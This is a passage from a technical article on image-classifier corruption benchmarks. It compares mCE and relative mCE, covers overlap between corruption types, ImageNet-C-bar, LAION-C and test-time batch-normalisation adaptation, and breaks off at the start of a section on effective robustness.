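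mCE divides each error rate by AlexNet's on the same corruption before averaging. A scores 60/90 = 66.7% on noise and 30/40 = 75% on brightness, while B scores 72/90 = 80% and 20/40 = 50%. A's 12-point lead on noise becomes 13.3 points because AlexNet's error there is 90%. B's 10-point lead on brightness becomes 25 points because AlexNet's error there is only 40%. B therefore has the lower mCE, at 65% compared with 70.8% for A.

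Relative mCE measures only the rise in error above clean error. A's error rises by 35 points under noise and 5 under brightness, while AlexNet's rises by 60 and 10, so A scores 58.3% and 50%. B's error rises by 62 and 10 points, so B scores 103.3% and 100%. A now does much better than B, largely because its clean error was higher. B's brightness score is twice A's, and so worse, although B classifies ten more of every hundred brightened images correctly.

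The choice of baseline can change how models rank, although any baseline produces a usable score. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline can replace AlexNet, even one that gets every image wrong. Dividing by that baseline's 100% error leaves the plain mean, which favours A.

The three scores are not enough to choose between the models, because the choice depends on how often each kind of image occurs, which the benchmark does not measure. If every image has one of the two corruptions, A makes fewer errors than B only when more than about 45% of the images are noisy. If a third of the images are clean and the rest are split evenly between the two corruptions, B gets 34% of the images wrong and A gets 38% wrong.

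### Equal weights that are not quite equal

ImageNet-C weights its fifteen corruption types equally, but mCE divides a model's error on each type by AlexNet's error on that type. AlexNet makes far more errors under impulse noise than under changed brightness, so a one-point improvement on brightness lowers mCE 1.6 times as much as a one-point improvement on impulse noise. Relative mCE divides instead by the rise in AlexNet's error from clean to corrupted images, which is 48.8 points for impulse noise and 13.0 for brightness, so an improvement on brightness counts almost four times as much as the same improvement on impulse noise.

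Corruption types on which AlexNet loses little can therefore dominate relative mCE. ResNet-50's two highest values are for elastic transformation and JPEG compression, which both have small divisors. Without those two types, its relative mCE would be 99.8 instead of 105.0. Relative robustness would still have barely changed, but it would no longer appear to have declined.

One corruption type can also have a large effect on mCE. SqueezeNet, a small network designed to save memory, has an mCE of 104.4. It does slightly better than AlexNet on fog, brightness and contrast, but its CE on JPEG compression is 134, which accounts for about half of its mCE's excess over 100.

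### Near-duplicate corruptions

Three of the fifteen corruption types are noise and four are blur, so together these make up 47% of the average. If a method that helps with one kind of noise also helps with the other two, the average counts much the same ability three times.

Laugros and colleagues measured this duplication with an overlapping score. To compare two corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they train three copies of a network: $m_1$ with $c_1$ added to half of the training images, $m_2$ with $c_2$ added to half, and a standard copy on clean images only. Write $R_c^m$ for the share of its clean accuracy that network $m$ keeps under corruption $c$. The score is

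$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2} - R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1} - R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption divided by the benefit of training on the tested one. If training on shot noise protects against Gaussian noise 80% as well as training on Gaussian noise does, and the reverse figure is 60%, the overlap is 0.7, the average of the two. The score is 0 if neither kind of training helps with the other corruption, and 1 if the two are interchangeable.

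On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, overlapped substantially. The pattern was very similar for two network designs, so it is probably not peculiar to one architecture.

The team then split ImageNet-C into the eight corruption types that overlapped most (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the remaining seven. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with versions trained by four methods meant to improve robustness. All four methods helped more on the overlapping types. The imbalance was largest for ANT, which trains a network on noise generated to make it misclassify images. ANT lowered the average CE by 21 points on the overlapping types and by 5 on the others.

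This imbalance can affect which method looks best. AugMix, a data augmentation method that mixes several altered copies of each picture, averaged 66 on the overlapping types and 65 on the others, where lower is better. ANT averaged 60 and 68. Over all fifteen types, ANT leads with about 64 to AugMix's 66. If the three noises counted as one type and the four blurs as another, and the averages over the overlapping types stayed the same, the two methods would be nearly tied.

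Laugros and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to the benchmark, since researchers had used ImageNet-C to judge three of the four methods. That is plausible, but the standard network also had more room to improve on the overlapping types, where its average CE was 81, against 73 on the others. Noise may also be easier to train against than snow. Counting noise three times is not necessarily wrong, because for a camera that often works in the dark, it may reflect real conditions better than counting noise once.

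Overlap between corruptions also depends on how the models differ. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) tested 6,466 small networks on CIFAR-10-C. The networks were trained the same way and differed only in how their layers were connected. When ranked by accuracy on each corruption type at severity 3, most of the rankings were nearly unrelated. The network with the best average may therefore be far from the best choice for a particular corruption.

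### Pooling mild and severe damage

CE also averages error rates over the five severities before any comparison. Suppose one model has error rates of 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 60% at severities 1 to 5 of a blur corruption, and another has 20% at every severity. Both average 20%, so they get the same CE. But the first is better for a phone camera that is occasionally slightly out of focus, and the second is better where heavy blur is common.

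Averages over severities can also hide unexpected failures on mildly corrupted images. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, which answer questions about images, uses 42 corruptions at three severities. To expose such failures, it reports the largest drop in accuracy from any corruption at low severity, along with the share of corruptions that lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. But the largest of 42 measured drops will tend to overstate the true maximum because it is partly due to chance, especially as the tests use only a fifth of the questions.

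### Different scores under similar names

Papers often use different averages for CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), for example, reports plain average error on CIFAR-10-C and mCE on ImageNet-C. Its method lowered a ResNeXt network's average error on CIFAR-10-C from 27.5% to 10.9%, but neither figure can be compared with an mCE.

Benz and colleagues report both plain accuracy and mCE on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Their ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10-C has an error of 26.0% and an mCE of 87.4, while the one for ImageNet-C has an error of 60.8% and an mCE of 76.7. The CIFAR network looks far better by plain error but worse by mCE. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ImageNet has a thousand, so we can't tell from either comparison which network is more robust.

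Converting between the two scores requires the error on each corruption type, since many different sets of errors have the same mean. It also requires AlexNet's errors, which *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists to six decimal places. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) reports both scores and points out that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways. It takes its images and AlexNet's errors from the same earlier study. Using the same source matters because dividing a model's error on images corrupted in memory by AlexNet's error on the published JPEG files would make the score partly reflect how the images were stored.

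The same name can refer to different formulas. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), which presents a benchmark for tissue images, uses "corruption error" for the plain mean error and "relative corruption error" for that mean divided by clean error. By the second formula, AlexNet would score 1.8 on ImageNet-C and ResNet-50 would score 2.5, because ResNet-50's error is divided by a smaller clean error.

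The set of corruption types also varies between papers. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compares methods at each severity of CIFAR-10-C by averaging over 19 types, including the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning. The comparison is fair within the paper because every method is tested on the same images, but the averages do not match those over 15 types. On ImageNet-C, adding the four extra types would change AlexNet's mean error from 78.9% to 78.1%. That change is larger than the 0.57-point gain in average accuracy that the paper reports for its own method.

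### Alternatives to the average

**A table of results by type** lets readers apply their own weights. Someone who needs a classifier for a foggy harbour can look up fog. But with fifteen numbers per model, or 75 with severities, there is often no clear winner. There was one on CIFAR-10-C, where AugMix lowered the error for every type at every severity. A model that does this also has the lower plain mean error and mCE, whatever weights they use. Its relative mCE could still be higher, because that also depends on clean error.

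The worst corruption type matters most when a single kind of failure would be dangerous. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests models that predict quantities such as air pollution from sensor readings. For each model, it reports the error on clean data, the error under the most damaging of eight simulated faults, and the worst deterioration relative to clean data. Reporting all three prevents a poor model from looking good just because it has little accuracy to lose.

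A worst-case score improves only when the result on the worst corruption type improves, and it depends heavily on which types the benchmark includes. The worst type can also change with the metric. For ResNet-50, it is impulse noise by error rate, frosted glass blur by CE, and elastic transformation by relative CE.

Curves of accuracy against severity show where accuracy begins to fall and whether it falls gradually or suddenly. They distinguish the two blur models that have the same corruption error (CE). But each corruption type needs its own curve, and averaging the curves again requires choosing how to weight the types. Severity levels are also not equivalent across types, so the same point on the horizontal axis means something different for each curve.

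**Weights based on overlap** reduce double counting. In a follow-up study, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by their overlapping scores. Across 21 models, the accuracy losses from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if they were in the same category and 0.10 if they were in different ones. A benchmark with the same number of corruptions from each category would therefore give equal weight to six fairly separate abilities.

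These categories depend partly on the method. The team stopped adding categories once the average correlation of overlapping scores within them passed 0.5, and one of the six is a mixed group that might have split further with more candidates. The calculation also takes a lot of computing, since measuring the overlaps among the fifteen ImageNet-C types alone required thirty trained models. Avoiding duplication is also a different goal from matching real use, because a rare kind of colour distortion can be unlike every other corruption but matter little to most users.

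**Ranking the models on each type** and combining the ranks avoids the choice of a reference model. *What are the best systems?* (2022) argues for this approach on language benchmarks because multiplying all the scores on one task by a constant can distort a ranking based on means, but not one based on ranks. Dividing by AlexNet's error is a rescaling of this kind. However, ranks discard the size of each difference. In the example above, A and B would tie with one win each, even if A's lead under noise were only a tenth of a point.

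### Images that no corruption affects

An average over corruption types is also an average over images, and many of those images may be poor tests of robustness. Bench-C, a benchmark for vision-language models, addresses this problem. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, an earlier version of their study mentioned above, built it from 4,000 multiple-choice questions about images. They tested three small models on corrupted versions of the images and removed every question on which no model's answer changed with the severity of a corruption. A model may, for instance, answer such a question from the wording alone.

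Such questions shrink the measured loss. Suppose they make up half of a test, and two models lose 10 and 20 percentage points of accuracy on the other half. Over the whole test, the models lose 5 and 10 points, so both look more robust and the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 5.

Sui and colleagues kept 849 questions, favouring those whose answers changed most and those that differed most in content from the ones already chosen. This saves computation and makes differences between models easier to see, but it does not necessarily make those differences much more certain. When two models are tested on the same questions, a question on which neither model's answer ever changes adds nothing to the total difference between their losses and almost nothing to the uncertainty of that difference.

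Sui and colleagues state that Bench-C does not estimate how common failures are, because its questions were deliberately selected to include many that are sensitive to corruption. The benchmark may also be somewhat harder for models that resemble the three used for the selection, since corruption is likely to affect them on the same questions.

Among the 13 models tested, Qwen2.5-VL had the highest clean accuracy, 66.7%, and the largest loss, 11.5 points. Falcon2-VLM lost only 4.0 points but started at 44.1%. Ranking the models by loss puts Falcon2-VLM first and Qwen2.5-VL last, although Qwen2.5-VL answers far more of the corrupted questions correctly.

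The average change in accuracy also hides that answers changed in both directions. Across all models and corruptions, 12.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8% went from wrong to right, for a net loss of 7.2 percentage points. Sui and colleagues interpret many of the corrections as a sign of instability, because they became more common at higher severities, where the models also lost more correct answers. A model that changes its answer at random will sometimes pick the right one when there are only a few options.

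### The case for one number

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a standard benchmark partly to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". An average fixed in advance stops researchers from choosing which corruption type to emphasise after they see the results. If two methods were equally good and chance decided each of fifteen independent comparisons, each method would almost certainly win at least one, and its inventors could present that corruption type as the important one. Corruption types are not independent, so a method would have fewer separate chances to win, but it would still have several.

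The average also shows when a method improves results on one corruption but worsens them on others. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried removing noise from images before passing them to ResNet-50. This improved results on noisy images, and a paper that reported only those results could have presented it as a success. But the procedure also slightly blurred images that had no noise, and the losses on other corruptions outweighed the gains, raising mCE from 76.7 to 82.1.

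This protection is weaker if researchers can choose between mean error, mCE and relative mCE after seeing the results. It works best when the benchmark fixes the headline score and the detailed results are public. The public leaderboard RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) comes close to this. It scores models by plain accuracy averaged over corruption types and severities, and for its CIFAR-10 models it also publishes the result for each type at each severity.

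## Does a better corruption score mean robustness to corruptions the model has not met?

A model can score higher on a leaderboard such as RobustBench without getting better at handling unfamiliar corruptions. The rules forbid training on the test corruptions, but developers who follow them may still have trained the model on altered images that happen to resemble the corrupted ones, or on huge numbers of web pictures that already include blur and heavy compression. Some models also adapt to the corruptions during the test.

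### Training on noise

Researchers disagree about how far training on one kind of distortion protects against another. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a separate network on each of several distortions and tested every network on all of them, using photographs from 16 broad categories such as dog and boat. Each network easily beat human observers on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount within fixed limits to each pixel. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

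Training on more distortions did not make the networks robust to a noise they had not met. The team trained two further networks, each on all the distortions except one of these two kinds of noise. Accuracy on the omitted noise was only 11% to 14%, compared with 6.25% for chance and above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got a much better result. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the network's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while its clean accuracy barely changed. Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so they also calculated the average without the three noise types, and this rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. The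 two averages imply that accuracy rose by about 32 percentage points on the noise types and by about 5 on the other twelve corruptions.

Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier study used far stronger noise. They also began with a trained network and kept half of each batch clean, differences that may have helped. Noise training can therefore protect against other kinds of damage, but the full average greatly exaggerates how much.

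Excluding the noise types from the score can also change which method looks best. Over all fifteen corruption types, the noise-trained network beat AugMix by 49.4% to 48.3%. Without the noise types, AugMix won by 50.4% to 47.1%. AugMix may also overlap with the test. It leaves out operations that directly duplicate test corruptions, such as contrast changes, but keeps posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels. Rusak and colleagues note that posterised pictures look similar to pictures with JPEG damage.

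### Measuring the resemblance

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, studied this kind of overlap. In one experiment, they trained CIFAR-10 networks on images made by overlaying several altered copies of a picture, then tested them on images with motion blur. Geometric alterations such as shifting helped a great deal, but colour alterations did not help. No training image had motion blur, but overlaid copies of a shifted picture look blurred.

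To measure the resemblance, they used a network trained without any of the alterations under study. Its last hidden layer turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, $\hat f(x)$. The effect of an alteration $t$ is the average change in that list over a fixed sample of images:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

Two alterations are similar if they have similar effects on these numbers, even if their algorithms have nothing in common. An augmentation method $p_a$ produces many different alterations. Mintun and colleagues draw a large sample $A$ of them and find the one closest to the average effect of a corruption $p_c$. They call the result the minimal sample distance:

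$$d(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

They use the closest alteration rather than the average one because a few similar training examples can be enough to keep error low. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error under impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

They then trained networks with 512 augmentation schemes, covering every combination of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so schemes closer to a corruption usually gave lower error on it. For impulse noise the correlation was 0.90. The measure worked poorly for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression, where the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.35.

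### ImageNet-C-bar

If resemblance explains much of the gain, the gain should shrink on corruptions that do not resemble those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and obscuring patterns. From these they assembled many candidate benchmarks, each about as hard as ImageNet-C for a network with ordinary training. They kept the ten corruption types that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C, and called the result ImageNet-C-bar. They settled the selection procedure before looking at how the augmentation methods performed.

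The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 networks. The last column is each method's improvement on ImageNet-C-bar divided by its improvement on ImageNet-C, both measured against ordinary training.

| Training | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-C-bar error (%) | Share of gain kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65 |
| Stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33 |
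| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, ties with AugMix on ImageNet-C but is 4.2 points worse on the new corruptions, where it is barely better than ordinary training. The methods that kept more than half of their gain all alter images in many different ways. For example, AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of image operations, and DeepAugment alters pictures by disturbing an image network's internal representation of them. The shares of the gain kept by ANT and the two DeepAugment rows are approximate, because those networks had different training settings from the ordinarily trained network.

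The new corruptions are not simply harder than those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that do not rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness. On the new corruptions, one had 1.1 points more error than on ImageNet-C, one had almost the same error, and three had 2.3 to 3.4 points less.

However, results on ImageNet-C-bar also depend on which corruptions it includes. Without two of its ten types, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have beaten ordinary training by no more than a quarter of a point. One of the two, a noise made of scattered dark pixels, is similar in concept to impulse noise, so the distance measure probably should not have rated it so different. The benchmark is good evidence that ImageNet-C overstates some methods' gains, but the exact shares would change with another set of corruptions.

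### Why training on noise can hurt under fog

Noise training can also make a network worse at handling other kinds of corruption. The noise-trained Inception v3 network described earlier lost accuracy under fog. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation based on spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and carry its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Gaussian noise affects all frequencies equally, but natural photographs contain little high-frequency content, so the noise overwhelms their fine detail first. Fog and changes in contrast mostly alter the low frequencies.

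Networks can classify images from either coarse colour or fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures, and the networks reached over 30% accuracy from blobs of colour and 50% from fine detail that people could hardly see. They argue that training on noise makes a network ignore fine detail and depend more on low frequencies, so it copes better with damage to the detail and worse with damage to the low frequencies.

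To put a number on each corruption $c$, they compare the damaged image with the original and calculate the share of the change that lies in the high frequencies:

$$\frac{\lVert H(c(x) - x)\rVert^2}{\lVert c(x) - x\rVert^2}$$

Here $H$ is a filter that keeps only high frequencies. The larger this share, the more noise training tended to help. On CIFAR-10-C, noise training raised accuracy from 68% to 92% under shot noise, but lowered it from 90% to 72% under fog and from 82% to 57% under reduced contrast. Average accuracy over the fifteen corruption types tested rose from 77% to 83%. But mCE, calculated with the ordinary network as the reference instead of AlexNet, fell only from 100 to 98, because the error under fog almost tripled.

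Two other experiments support this account. A network given only the low frequencies, without noise training, also did better under shot noise and worse under fog and reduced contrast. When the team added noise only at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

In a third experiment, Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog. Accuracy at the highest fog severity fell from 74% to 46%, when it should have risen if matching frequencies were enough. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail but not low frequencies, which contain most of the information in a photograph. Frequency therefore helps explain the harm from noise training, but matching frequencies is not a reliable way to avoid it.

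*AR2* (2025) describes a method with similar trade-offs, which repairs a network for one target corruption at a time. Its mCE on ImageNet-C was 10.1 points lower than AugMix's, but its clean error was about two points higher. On the other corruption types, repaired networks did at least as well as before in 138 of 210 cases and were less robust in the remaining 72.

### Damage that is already on the web

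In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on huge web collections. They searched LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, and easily found pictures resembling each of the four groups of ImageNet-C corruptions. A high ImageNet-C score might mean a model generalises well, or only that it saw plenty of blurred and compressed pictures in training.

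Scores on ImageNet-C have risen. Li and colleagues assembled 40 models that each reach at least 60% accuracy, compared with 39% for the original ResNet-50. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested how well CLIP and other models recognise selected concepts, and found that only two of 19 corruption types, Gaussian noise and shot noise, consistently reduced performance across models.

But some web-trained models still do poorly on the benchmark. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP averages only 25.7% on the fifteen corruption types of ImageNet-C, with 55.0% under changed brightness and 13.0% under Gaussian noise. This average is directly comparable with the 39% for ResNet-50 only if both cover the same severities, and studies of adaptation often use only severity 5.

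**The new distortions.** Li and colleagues designed six distortions that are unlikely to appear even in a web collection, each at five strengths:

- *Mosaic* replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average colour.
- *Vertical lines* redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- *Glitched* shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- *Luminance checkerboard* makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.
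- *Geometric shapes* covers the picture with circles, squares and stars.
- *Stickers* covers it with small pieces of other photographs.

They applied these to 4,368 ImageNet validation images in 16 broad categories, which produced 131,040 distorted images.

The LAION-C paper checked that its distortions were new by using CLIP to extract features from the images in LAION-C, ImageNet-C and the LAION collection. By a standard measure of distance between sets of images, LAION-C was about 70 from the LAION collection, and ImageNet-C was about 40. Models also did worse on LAION-C, but that alone is weak evidence that the distortions were new, since a distortion can also make a test harder by destroying information.

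They therefore further trained one large model on more than 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from about 57% to 88%, so most of the pictures still contain enough information to identify the category. Even this model reached only 67% on stickers. The team had set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a mid-sized model would score at chance.

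The researchers compared people with 58 vision models, as well as with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024. In a laboratory, 19 people classified 11,400 pictures in total, seeing each for 2.5 seconds. The best model, a version of EVA, scored 67.5% on average. GPT-4o scored 54.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% and a ResNet-50 19.9%. People averaged 47.0%, and the figure for the "best human observer" was 55.2%.

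The table compares people with the best of the 18 models that have published scores for each distortion.

| Distortion | Best model (%) | Best person (%) | Average person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

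The "best human observer" figure of 55.2% is the average of the best human score on each of the six distortions. Each participant saw only two distortions, so the figure combines several people's results. Using the best scores favours humans, which strengthens the finding that the best models do at least as well as humans overall.

The models' lead comes entirely from the last three distortions, though. On the first three, the best people average 64%, and the winning EVA model averages 58%. On the last three, the same model leads by 77% to 46%. Even the weakest setting of the shapes and stickers hides more than 60% of the object, and the strongest hides more than 90%. Li and colleagues suggest that models use what remains of the background, which can be a good clue to the category even when the model doesn't recognise the object.

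Training may also have prepared some models for hidden objects, since a distortion that is absent from the web can still resemble something in their training. EVA's pretraining included filling in missing parts of images, which Li and colleagues mention as a possible reason for its success. The scores of the BEiT models, which also trained this way, partly support the idea. The larger one came second on stickers with 43.8% but scored only 11.8% on geometric shapes, so practice with missing parts does not protect against every kind of obstruction.

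Models and people also made different mistakes. Their agreement on which images they got right or wrong stayed below about 0.45, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A model that matches a person's average accuracy may therefore fail on images that the person finds easy.

ImageNet-C scores are still useful despite the LAION-C results. The two benchmarks' rankings of the 40 models had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so they put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order. Mintun and colleagues provide further evidence that web training does more than make models familiar with the test. One of their five models without a focus on augmentation had trained on a very large set of loosely labelled pictures, and its error rose only from 38.1% on ImageNet-C to 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar. Neither study trained the same model with and without the corrupted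 web pictures, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from exposure.

### Adapting during the test

A model can also become familiar with a corruption while taking the test. The simplest method uses batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales each internal feature. If a feature has the value $z$, the network subtracts a mean $\mu$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$:

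$$z' = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}$$

After training, the network normally keeps $\mu$ and $\sigma$ fixed at their values for the training images. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on clean images. A strong response of 18 becomes $(18-10)/4 = 2$. Now suppose low contrast reduces the mean to 6 and the standard deviation to 1, so that the same object produces a response of 8. With the old statistics, this becomes $(8-10)/4 = -0.5$, and the later layers receive a weak signal instead of a strong one. With statistics recomputed on the low-contrast images, it becomes $(8-6)/1 = 2$ again.

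Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, applied this to ImageNet-C. They gave the network batches of images with the same corruption at the same severity, without labels, and recomputed the statistics for each batch. When a batch has only $n$ images, they mix its mean $\mu_t$ with the training mean $\mu_s$, and do the same for the variance:

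$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

The number $N$ sets how much weight the training images get. With $N = 16$ and one test image, that image contributes 1/17 of the mean.

Recomputing the statistics from all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2. Using only eight images lowered it to 65.0, and using one lowered it to 71.4. All 25 networks in a standard software library improved, typically by about 10 points. Benz and colleagues independently found similar benefits at around the same time. These gains suggest that much of the useful information remains in the network, but on the wrong scale.

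Adaptation can change the ranking of training methods. ANT had a lower (better) mCE than AugMix without adaptation, 63.4 against 65.3, but AugMix had the lower mCE when both were adapted, 51.0 against 53.6. A leaderboard that mixes adapted and unadapted scores would therefore compare different abilities.

Adaptation also helps less after large-scale pretraining. It lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet by 9.9 points, but made almost no difference to the same network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, and made a larger version slightly worse. In the 2026 study of CLIP, a method that adapts class prototypes raised average accuracy only from 25.7% to 26.3%.

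### Single images and mixed damage

An adapted score measures how well a model handles a damaged picture after seeing others with the same damage, which makes the test a form of domain adaptation. In the usual test, the model handles each damaged picture without first seeing others like it.

When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruption types and severities together, recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics reduced ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The reduction was 11.5 points when the corruptions were kept separate. A mean over foggy, noisy and blurred pictures does not suit any of them particularly well. Networks with other forms of normalisation, which do not depend on the batch, had errors of about 57% on the shuffled images.

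Schneider and colleagues reply that many real shifts persist. A hospital scanner produces the same kind of image all day, dirt stays on a lens, and a car drives through the same snowstorm for many minutes. In these cases the usual test underestimates what a system could achieve, so they recommend reporting scores both with and without adaptation. The argument is sound if the system can collect enough images before conditions change. It does not apply to a phone app that receives one photograph from each user.

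Even when the corruption stays constant, a batch may contain an unusual mixture of objects. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (2022) points out that recomputing the statistics works best when each batch contains the classes in the same proportions as the training data. Benchmark batches usually meet this condition because researchers shuffle the images. But if a camera trap photographs a herd of deer for an hour, the new statistics would partly reflect the deer instead of the weather.

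Some methods also change some of the network's weights. The widely used TENT adjusts them to make the model's predictions on each batch more confident. *TTN* (2023) reports higher error for TENT when batches are small or the corruption keeps changing. The weights updated on one batch are used on the next, which may have a different corruption. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) describes a worse failure, in which the model ends up giving every image the same label.

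These conditions get more attention in research from 2026. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) tests its method on single images, mixed corruptions and uneven classes as well as on the usual batches. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) updates the model after every image and restores the original weights if too many stored class examples start to receive the same label. But on CIFAR-10-C the model sees 10,000 images in a row with the same corruption at severity 5, so the test does not cover corruption that changes from one image to the next.

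Failures may be uncommon in milder settings. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested three adaptation methods on every corruption type and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Each method did worse than the unadapted model in only a few conditions, mostly mild changes in appearance that the model already handled well. None collapsed during a run of 256 batches without a reset. But mild corruption may be the most common kind in images from a deployed camera, in which case a method could raise the benchmark average and still lower accuracy in use.

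### When exposure is a fair way to become robust

Training on more kinds of damage is a legitimate way to make a model robust. People have also seen plenty of rain, shadow and dirty windows, and we still call their vision robust. If a company knows its cameras produce a particular kind of noise, it should train its model on that noise. A test on the same noise then predicts accuracy with those cameras, but gives little information about accuracy on new kinds of damage.

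The argument extends to unanticipated corruptions only if training on many corruptions also helps with others. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C by training on every corruption except the one in the test. Compared with ordinary training, this improved accuracy for 12 of the 13 corruption types they tried. Accuracy rose from 54% to 90% under impulse noise, for example, and from 82% to 90% under reduced contrast. But the network tested on impulse noise had trained on shot noise and speckle noise, which are similar. Under fog, which has fewer similar corruptions in the benchmark, the gain was less than one point.

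These results look far better than the 11% to 14% that Geirhos and colleagues found in a similar experiment. They also trained their networks on a different kind of noise from the one they tested, but the noise was much stronger. Training on one kind of noise therefore doesn't guarantee protection against another, even if the two look alike to people. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that people recognised objects under distortions they had almost certainly never seen before, so human robustness cannot come only from exposure to the same distortions.

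It seems that a developer who does not know which corruptions to expect can train on many different alterations and lose little accuracy on familiar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 alterations from AugMix and trained networks on different selections of them. Using only those closest to the test corruptions improved accuracy by about one percentage point over ordinary AugMix, while using only the most distant ones reduced it by about five. Mixing a few relevant alterations with many irrelevant ones worked nearly as well as using relevant ones alone.

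Such a model must be tested on corruptions unlike those in its training set to show that it can handle new ones. One option is to train on clean images alone, as *ODF-Net* (2026) does before testing on CIFAR-10-C, but this rules out training on corrupted images, which is a useful method. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) instead trains an adapter on all fifteen standard corruption types and tests it on the four extra ones. Two of these, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, closely resemble corruptions in the training set. Mintun and colleagues recommend choosing the held-out corruptions by their measured distance from the others, since excluding corruptions from training by name leaves such near-duplicates in the test.

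## Do scores on synthetic corruptions predict performance on real photographs?

Even LAION-C, with its unfamiliar distortions, consists of algorithmically altered pictures, whereas most users of a classifier care about photographs straight from a camera. A good corruption score might support the narrow claim that the model handles the real version of the same damage, so that results on simulated fog predict results in real fog. It might also support the broader claim that the model is robust in general, including to new places, styles and viewpoints.

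### Effective robustness

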